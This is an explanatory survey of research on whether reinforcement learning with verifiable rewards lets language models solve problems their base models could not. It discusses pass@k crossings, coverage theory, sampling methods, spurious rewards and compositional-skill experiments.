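It is more useful to ask how the difficulty of learning depends on the probability of a correct answer than whether that probability is zero. Theorists study this through the base model's coverage, meaning how well its samples cover good answers. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure coverage by the largest ratio π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one. For the 1% problem above, the ratio is about 100.

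According to the paper, when coverage is poor, meaning the base model rarely produces correct responses, the model has to generate more answers. The number that someone has to score need not rise, because a clever algorithm can choose which answers are worth scoring. In the paper's worst case, one prompt has one hidden correct response. An algorithm then has three options: search blindly through the model's possible settings, which takes exponentially long; sample from the base model until the correct response turns up; or score at least an eighth of all possible responses.

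This proof covers models that reweight the base model using a fixed set of features, which is much like training only a network's last layer. The learner can get responses only by sampling. Since the worst case has a single prompt, the learner has no easier problems to learn from.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask how pretraining produces coverage. They measure the share of good responses that a model produces at least N times too rarely, and prove that this share must be small for Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, to work. They also prove that training on text prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves the usual measure of prediction error. They assume that the pretraining data contain good responses to the task at some minimum rate, and that some setting of the model could match the data exactly. Their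 proof doesn't extend to GRPO, for which they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study an algorithm closer to the one used in practice. They assume fixed features and exactly one correct answer per question. If the base model gives a correct answer with probability α, the number of answers the algorithm must score grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

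The number of tries needed no longer grows exponentially with the answer's length if each token can be checked to see whether the answer is still on track. With ten options per token, a random 20-token answer is correct once in 10^20 tries. With a check after every token, finding the correct answer takes at most ten tries per position, or 200 in all. The base model is the same in both cases, so how much reinforcement can change a model depends on the feedback as well as on the starting model.

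### How the starting point moves

After the first update, the samples come from the updated model rather than the base model. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that learning depends at every stage on the current model's coverage, which may be much better or much worse than the base model's.

In one constructed case, the base model gives the best answer at least once in six tries, yet simple policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare before it recovers. The average reward rises throughout. This can't happen on a single question with right-or-wrong scores, because the average reward is then the success rate. It requires partial credit, so that a decent answer can become more likely at the expense of the best one. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, since a penalty weak enough to allow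 near-optimal performance is also weak enough to allow the best answer to become rare along the way.

Their remedy is to keep replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. Each stage can then stay close to its own reference while the model moves far from the original over many stages. In the example with β = 0.1, the first stage raises the chance of solving the one-in-a-million problem to 2.2%. Starting from 2.2%, the same penalty allows 99.8% at the next stage. Huang and colleagues note that several prominent training recipes already reset the reference this way. Resets still can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but they let any other probability keep rising, so the penalty limits only how fast it rises at each stage.

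### Weights shared across questions

The reweighting formula treats each answer to each question as if it had its own dial. A real network has one set of weights for all of them, so an update computed from one question also changes the answers to others. Suppose the training program reinforces answer y to question x. For a small step of size α, the change in the log-probability of some other answer y′ to some other question x′ is approximately

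α · A · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y′ | x′)

The last two factors form a dot product, which is positive when the same changes to the weights make both answers more likely. Training can change the probability of y′ even if the model has never sampled it and x′ is not in the training set, which is why the support argument fails for real networks. The dot product can also be negative, in which case reinforcing a correct answer to one question makes the correct answer to another less likely.

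Suppose a problem takes four steps, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 tries. Only about one in 1,250 groups of eight samples would contain a success, so training on the full problem would teach the model almost nothing for a long time. On questions that require only one of the steps, 57% of groups would contain a success. If practice on those questions raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, it would solve the full problem about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even though it had never been rewarded for solving it. Nearly every group on the full problem would then contain a success.

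The starting model would probably not have solved this problem in 1,000 samples, so the solution would count as constructed. Yet training rewarded only steps that the model already took one time in ten.

The arithmetic favours reinforcement because it assumes that a step practised alone works equally well inside a chain, and that the model knows when to use it. These assumptions may not hold, since Qu's models could perform each of the two digit-string operations but not combine them. Someone also has to supply the easier questions. Sharing weights across questions doesn't guarantee that training avoids the exponential scaling, because the model that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse shares them and is still subject to that scaling in the worst case.

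The mathematics shows that the reward signal in each update comes from behaviour that the current model has sampled, but it doesn't determine where thousands of updates lead. That depends on whether the training questions include some that the model can already solve occasionally, and on how far progress on those carries over to the rest, which researchers have to measure.

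## Can the base model already solve what the trained model solves?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yang Yue and colleagues gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions the same problems and the same number of attempts. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but with a hundred or more, the base models usually caught up and then solved more problems than the trained ones. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's abilities limit what current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can achieve.

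### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another group had already trained each of these with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues added two trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, known for high scores on the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

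Each model answered every question at least 128 times, and 1,024 times on the smallest benchmarks. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and the sampling temperature was 0.6, below the neutral value of 1. The base models got the same prompts as the trained models, without the worked examples that researchers often include to show base models what kind of answer to write.

On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model led by nearly 30 points at small k, but the base model overtook it as k grew. For one pair of 7B models, Yue and colleagues listed which of the 30 AIME problems each model solved at least once. The base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

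They found similar patterns in programming and in geometry problems with pictures, although the starting models in those comparisons had already had other post-training. In one list of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

To see what longer training does, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

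| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model did not outperform the trained models in every test. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Even with 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models solved more problems than the base model, though only by between one and six.

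### What a crossing means

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving any given problem in a benchmark on each attempt. After training, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. The base model scores 1% with one attempt and 1 − 0.99^k with k attempts, which passes 50% at k = 69 and reaches about 72% at k = 128.

If the trained model had instead kept its 1% chance of solving each problem in the second half, it would score 86% at k = 128 and the curves would never cross. So a crossing shows that training made some problems much harder for the model, though the model may also have learned to solve others that it couldn't before.

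Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and tracked the test problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model began solving some of these early in the run, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems occasionally, since 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%.

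They attribute the losses to most updates going to the wrong problems. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from eight wrong answers to a problem, but their method gives each wrong answer a score of −1, which pushes the model away from what it has just tried.

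### How solid are the crossings?

Some of the published crossings may be due to chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine publicly available trained models, including the four that Yue and colleagues took from the other group, on 1,000 problems. All four fell visibly behind their base models at some k between 25 and 74, but only one of these crossings was statistically supported, and only narrowly, before any correction for the number of tests. Yang also calculated that 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a small crossing reliably, and the 2024 AIME has only 30. The retest therefore weakens the original evidence but doesn't show that the crossings are false.

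The limit on answer length also matters. For one 1.5B model, Yang found no crossing with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. At the shortest limit, the starting model hit the limit on 31% of its answers and the trained model on 12%, so the limit hid some of what the starting model could do.

Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that were new to the study. Two 1.5B models scored 8 and 11 points higher than their starting model with one attempt per problem, but about 2 points lower with 128 attempts. Two 7B models showed no clear loss. All four started from models already trained to imitate solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so this test is weaker evidence about true base models.

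For each of the two 1.5B models, the loss came from 33 problems, about 3% of the total, that the starting model had solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. The starting model's success rate on a problem did not determine whether it would be lost. The starting model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, one of the trained models solved one of these problems 105 times and never solved the other.

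On the lost problems, the trained models gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. Even when Yang gave one of them the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, usually most of it, the model still went wrong in 83% of attempts. Of the 27 problems that the starting model had solved only once, one trained model never solved 16 and the other never solved 12, but the rest typically became about seven times as likely to be solved. Among these hardest problems, the share lost is close to the half lost in the toy case.

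### Did the base model reason or guess?

The most important objection to Yue's conclusion is that a correct answer may come from bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the example of an AIME problem about a rhombus. The 32B base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the figure's centre, but still got the correct answer, 480. We should expect some correct answers to be accidental when the model has 1,024 attempts and there are only 1,000 possible answers.

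Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but an attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had another language model, with 8 billion parameters, check each one three times.

They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH500 and another competition set, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and the trained model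 showed no improvement on Minerva.

They also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers encourages sound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly, and that these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. Then 26% of all attempts earn a reward. In a large group, GRPO gives the sound attempts an average advantage of +1.46 and the flawed ones −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. But the proof assumes a model that already reasons soundly some of the time, so it is as consistent with reinforcement drawing out existing reasoning as with reinforcement building something new.

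Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they took the questions that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model answered 25 such questions, with at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model also answered 25, with at least one valid solution for 23. They did the same for the 2024 AIME, after removing 12 problems whose answers a model might guess. The base model had valid solutions to five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are tiny, but they give no sign that the base model relied more on luck than the trained model did.

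The two groups may also have judged solutions by different standards. One base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and the method is sound. Wen's checking model had instructions to look for calculation errors and missing steps, so it should reject this solution. Some of the gap on CoT-pass@k may therefore reflect how carefully the trained model writes out its work, although that doesn't explain errors like treating a rhombus as a square.

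Yue and colleagues found that the base models also caught up on programming, where a program must pass a whole set of tests, which is nearly impossible by guesswork. Wen's objection seems right for the AIME at large k, where ordinary pass@k gives the base model too much credit, but it doesn't account for the programming results. Average curves also don't show how many problems, if any, the trained model solved validly and the base model never did.

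### Were the trained model's answers already likely?

A base model could match a trained model's score by solving problems differently, so Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was similar to its perplexity on its own most predictable solutions.

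This test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a model would produce a particular text, because it is an average over tokens. If the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to one crucial step in a 1,000-token solution, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though the model would almost never take it.

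Karan and Du (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely answers more likely, the same effect should be possible without training. So they raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and sampled in proportion to the result, which makes an answer that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely.

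Lowering the temperature sharpens each choice of token separately, whereas Karan and Du's method sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose answers can begin with A or B. A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a total of 0.12, so A becomes the more likely beginning. Squaring the probabilities of the first token gives A 0.16 and B 0.36, so B remains more likely. Karan and Du's method therefore favours a beginning that leads to one very likely answer over one that leads to many moderately likely ones.

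There are too many possible answers to list, so the program approximates this distribution. It writes a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version, choosing partly at random and partly by how likely each is under the base model. After ten such steps, it moves on to the next block. The program uses no information about whether an answer is correct. It generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

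For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores with one final answer per question were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, Karan and Du's sampler recovered 87% of the gain from GRPO, but lowering the base model's temperature alone recovered 67%. Much of what training appeared to add was just less randomness. With many attempts per problem, the sampler also solved more problems than the trained model. The sampler compares even better with GRPO on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO had barely improved that model's mathematics and had made its programming worse.

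Later samplers obtained similar results more efficiently. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat Karan and Du's method in 13 of 16 tests, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 75.8% on MATH500 with the same Qwen model.

Karan and Du's sampler does much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH500, it raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% after GRPO. Long answers seem to be part of the problem, because the sampler nearly doubled the share of AIME responses with no final answer. A better sampler might do more, but so far sharpening a base model's output distribution has not matched training on hard mathematics.

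Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. Across 120 AIME problems, the base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, so the combination achieved about 90% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%.

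The base model evidently has most of the mathematical skill these solutions require, since it wrote 96% of the tokens. The other 4%, about 250 tokens in a typical response of 6,200, came from the trained model, which had learned which choices to make. If the base model had a 40% chance of making each of these choices, it would make them all about once in 10^99 attempts. So the base model might almost never write a text that the trained model writes routinely, even if the two differ on only a few percent of tokens. It might still solve the problem, since there are many routes to a correct answer.

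### When the rewards are random

The 2025 study "Spurious Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to correctness. According to a survey, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the Qwen models also improved when rewarded for format alone or for incorrect answers.

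Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the improvement after training on them must come from something the model already had. It is less clear why this training helps at all. If a coin flip decides each reward, every kind of answer gets the same reward on average, so the average policy gradient is zero.

The clipping rule is one proposed explanation for the effect of random rewards. In a common version, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the cap at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it because no probability can exceed 100%. Random updates may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, and random rewards would strengthen that habit if this explanation is right.

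Critics suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH500 problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each problem, the model could supply the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The improvement from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random rewards make the Qwen models more likely to retrieve memorised answers.

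*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training questions came from sources that do not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's published list. This deals with contaminated training questions, but memorised test questions could still inflate a score, and the paper accepts that others have found contamination in test sets such as MATH500.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ruled out memorisation of the training questions by replacing them with random tokens, and it decided the rewards by coin toss. Accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% for one version of OLMo-2, provided the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to Qwen2.5-Math. Large gains can therefore come from bringing out a way of responding that the model already had.

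Some of these gains probably come from better answer formatting. A model can fail a test because it doesn't put its answer in the place the grading program checks, and reinforcement learning quickly fixes that. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Baseline scores vary a good deal for such reasons. Qwen2.5-7B scores 34.5% on MATH500 in Yue's experiments and 49.8% in Karan and Du's.

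True and random rewards produce similar gains on a benchmark the model may have memorised, but the gains differ more on uncontaminated benchmarks. The experiments therefore don't establish that true rewards do only what random rewards do, but they show that a large rise in a test score is, by itself, poor evidence that a model has learned to solve anything new.

### The contrast with distillation

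Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns by SFT to imitate a stronger model's solutions, extends what a model can solve. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Unlike a version trained with RLVR, it scored well above the base model at both small and large k.

This fits the view that new behaviour has to come from outside the model, but the comparison is uneven. R1 is a far larger model, and the student learned from long solutions that the RLVR model never saw. DeepSeek also trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so the student may have learned abilities that reinforcement learning helped build in R1. Distillation shows that a 7B model can learn more than RLVR taught it, but it can't show where R1's abilities came from.

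Yang's comparison was more closely matched and did not use a stronger model as teacher. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and one pool of 8,000 problems, Yang trained four models with GRPO and one by SFT on the 1,405 problems that came with written solutions. Each model received between 100 and 132 updates. On 3,000 new problems, GRPO improved results more with one attempt per problem, gaining 23 points in one run, compared with 12 for SFT. By about 200 attempts, all four GRPO models had fallen behind the base model. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the SFT model solved 24 more.

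The differences at 4,096 attempts are under one percentage point, and only one of the four GRPO crossings passed Yang's statistical test. The base model gave about 18 different final answers per problem, the SFT model nearly 9, and the GRPO models about 4. SFT's advantage may come partly from preserving more of what the base model could do, rather than from teaching it more.

### Which models and tasks?

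Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the training runs were short. Yue's longest controlled run lasted 450 steps, and the runs by Chen, Zheng and colleagues lasted 140. Qwen models appear in almost every experiment. Wen and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether Qwen2.5-32B solves the easier problems by reasoning or from memory, because they don't know what was in its pretraining data.

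The chosen tasks also leave little room to show new abilities. Mathematics and programming are common in pretraining text, and Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts. A trained model could show that it had learned to solve something new within the same number of attempts on only the 19 remaining problems. In the harder competition set from Yue's experiments, about 250 of 821 problems remained unsolved, so the falling scores there are more informative.

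Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods. They note that language has a far larger space of possible moves than the games that programs have learned to play from scratch. They suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration, or repeated interaction with an environment might let language models go beyond what they learned in pretraining.

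## When does reinforcement teach solutions the base model could not find?

Yue and colleagues thought that longer training, among other changes, might take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues argue in ProRL (2025) that it does. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, the claim is that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point to ProRL's gains on synthetic reasoning tasks, where base models are weak. Pretraining text contains little material on such tasks, unlike the mathematics and programming that Yue and colleagues tested.

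Gains of this kind are hard to interpret when researchers don't know what was in the starting model's pretraining data, because they can't tell whether the model lacked a skill or had it but seldom used it. Several groups have therefore designed tasks that let them control which skills a model has before reinforcement begins.

### Learning f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function changes a string of letters and has a name, such as func_16, that gives no hint of what it does. The researchers first showed the model each function's code and collected its correct worked answers. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the shortened prompts and those answers, so that it had to remember what each function does. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters,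 so it turns "tihess" into "tihes".

The next problems applied one function to the output of another. If the second function sorts letters alphabetically, the pair turns "tihess" into "ehist". The reward depended only on the final string. The test problems combined functions that the model had learned individually but had not seen during reinforcement.

As a comparison, Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples answers to the same problems and then learns to imitate its own correct ones. Accuracy on the test problems was:

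| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although training included no chains longer than two.

The three-function result is weak evidence that reinforcement built a new ability, because the starting model already solved about 5% of those problems in a single attempt. If that rate were the same for every problem, 64 attempts would solve 96% of them. Chains of five functions are a better test. On these, the reinforced model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues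 had found on mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new abilities because they trained and tested on problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts.

The model's mistakes also changed. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's answers ignored the nesting, for example by working out one function and stopping. In more than a third, the model misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement on two-function problems, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was an error in working out a single function.

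Yuan and colleagues then tried the models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model fine-tuned on Countdown's basic skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, with no reward for Countdown in either case. A model that had practised pairs of string functions without first learning Countdown's basics failed completely.

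### Practice on parts is not enough

An earlier paper, *OMEGA* (2025), rewarded models for separate mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of any reward for combining skills, and their own experiment with single functions supports this explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills.

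The effect also appears in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving one requires the answer to the other. A 4B model trained with reinforcement on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Because the models trained without pairs already solved many of these chains, the result is stronger evidence that practice on combinations generalises to longer chains than that it creates new abilities.

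A model might improve on long chains just by learning to keep going for longer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates length from structure by drawing each Countdown solution as a tree. The expression (a + b) × (c + d) divides the work evenly between two branches, whereas a − (b × (c + d)) puts nearly all of it on the right. Reinforcement taught models to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and to use tree shapes they had not met in training, so they had learned more than to keep going for longer. But they did not learn to combine operations equally well in every arrangement. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first, and trees that lean to the right stayed unreliable even when they were no deeper than others.

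### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

Llama's pretraining data presumably included a lot of code with nested function calls, so Yuan's experiment can't rule out that reinforcement amplified a way of combining functions that Llama already had. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise this objection, and they avoid it in their own experiment by writing all the pretraining data for their letter-rewriting network.

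The network's compressed steps were useful because its answers were limited to 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time could solve the easiest problems within that limit, but each higher level of difficulty needed one more step, so the network had to find a shorter route. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

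For roughly the first 5,000 rounds of training, the network mostly got better at applying single rules. Valid compressed steps then became more common, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. By the end, most of the compressed steps were ones the network had used earlier in training. Someone who stopped the run at 5,000 rounds would have concluded that reinforcement only strengthens existing skills. These numbers may not hold for large language models, but the delay is a reason not to draw firm conclusions from short runs.

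Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved the network faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, which the reward did not forbid, since it checked only the format and the final letter. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by comparing what each method learns from a group of answers. If n of G answers are correct, and a certain kind of step appears in k₊ of the correct answers and k₋ of the wrong ones, GRPO makes that step more likely when

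k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

is positive, and less likely when it is negative. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and an invalid step appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones. The expression is then 1/2 − 2/2, or −0.5, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and imitates the correct ones in full, including the invalid step.

What the network learned under reinforcement still depended on its pretraining text. That text contained steps that expand a letter into a string and steps that contract a string into a letter, and the later problems required contraction. Abdulsalam and colleagues prepared one version of the text with about as many contractions as a version that had worked well, but with fewer examples of several contractions in a row. After pretraining on this version, the network developed far fewer compressed steps under reinforcement.

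The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model. The model had to simplify logic circuits, which combine true and false values through gates such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). Meaningless tokens stood for the gates, and the researchers used supervised examples to teach the model what each token meant and how to remove one gate at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers of up to 128 tokens.

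The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time within the limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. The researchers checked each step by exact logic and found that every success used at least one valid shortcut that removed several gates at once, and none depended on an invalid shortcut.

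They also counted how often the model used particular shortcuts correctly on new circuits where they applied:

| Shortcut | Required during reinforcement? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | no | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model could not have memorised particular strings. The model also extended what it had learned to X OR (Y XOR Y), which, like the two required shortcuts, contains a part whose value never changes. It never used the last shortcut, a standard law of logic called absorption. If reinforcement had only drawn out logic that Qwen learned in pretraining, we might have expected the model to use absorption too, although the disguised gates may have made it hard to recognise.

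These circuits are hard because of the length limit, so the scores may overstate how much the model gained. Before reinforcement, it solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of the longer ones by removing one gate at a time. Reinforcement clearly gave the model a shorter procedure, but it may not have enabled the model to solve any circuit that it could not have solved before with a higher limit.

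### When a model has the parts but never combines them

Reinforcement can fail even when a model already knows every operation it needs. Qu showed this with small models that were taught two operations on digit strings, rotating the string and adding three to its first digit. Qu gave the models different supervised training, then the same 150 GRPO updates. The scores below are for new problems that mix both operations, and the scores after reinforcement are averages over three runs.

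| Model and earlier training | One attempt, before and after | 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, rotation only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6%, 45% | 18%, 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75%, 99% | 89%, 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, both operations separately | 0%, 48% | 0%, 50% |

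Qu proposes that two measurements taken before reinforcement predict what reinforcement can do: how often the model produces a complete correct solution, and how well it performs each primitive on its own. When both are high, as is clearly the case for Qwen3-1.7B with 300 mixed examples, the model is in the amplification regime, where reinforcement makes existing solutions more reliable. When the model has the primitives but complete solutions are rare, Qu calls it composition-limited. Reinforcement can then help only if training happens to produce some successes to reward. When a primitive is missing as well, the model is acquisition-limited and usually has to learn the missing skill by other means first. The boundaries between these regimes are gradual and shift with the number of samples that can be drawn.

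After reinforcement on 100 mixed examples, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with both one attempt and 64, which would not be expected if training only amplified existing behaviour. But the trained model scored only about three percentage points higher with 64 attempts than with one. It must have solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, or done much better in some of the three runs than in others.

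Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement, so it is not a clear exception, even though it also scored zero on the test beforehand and yet learned. At that success rate, it would solve none of 150 similar problems about 64% of the time. Its zero therefore doesn't show that the test problems were harder for it than the training problems. Predicting whether reinforcement will work calls for testing the model on a large sample of the training problems.

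Measuring the primitives was less informative. Some of Qu's models learned rotation separately but saw addition only in 300 mixed examples. These models failed almost every test of addition on its own, though they performed it correctly within some complete solutions. By Qu's measure they lacked a primitive, yet reinforcement raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.3% to 17%. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing primitives predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions does.

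*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar failure on chains of algebra problems in which each part depends on the result of the previous one. Reinforcement on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first been trained on supervised examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement achieved nothing, even though the model could solve the parts separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan's results. The most likely explanation is that Yuan's reinforcement began with pairs, some of which the model could already solve, so there were successes to reward from the start.

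### Problems just out of reach

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the problems used for reinforcement learning should be. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. The pretrained models sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer did not count.

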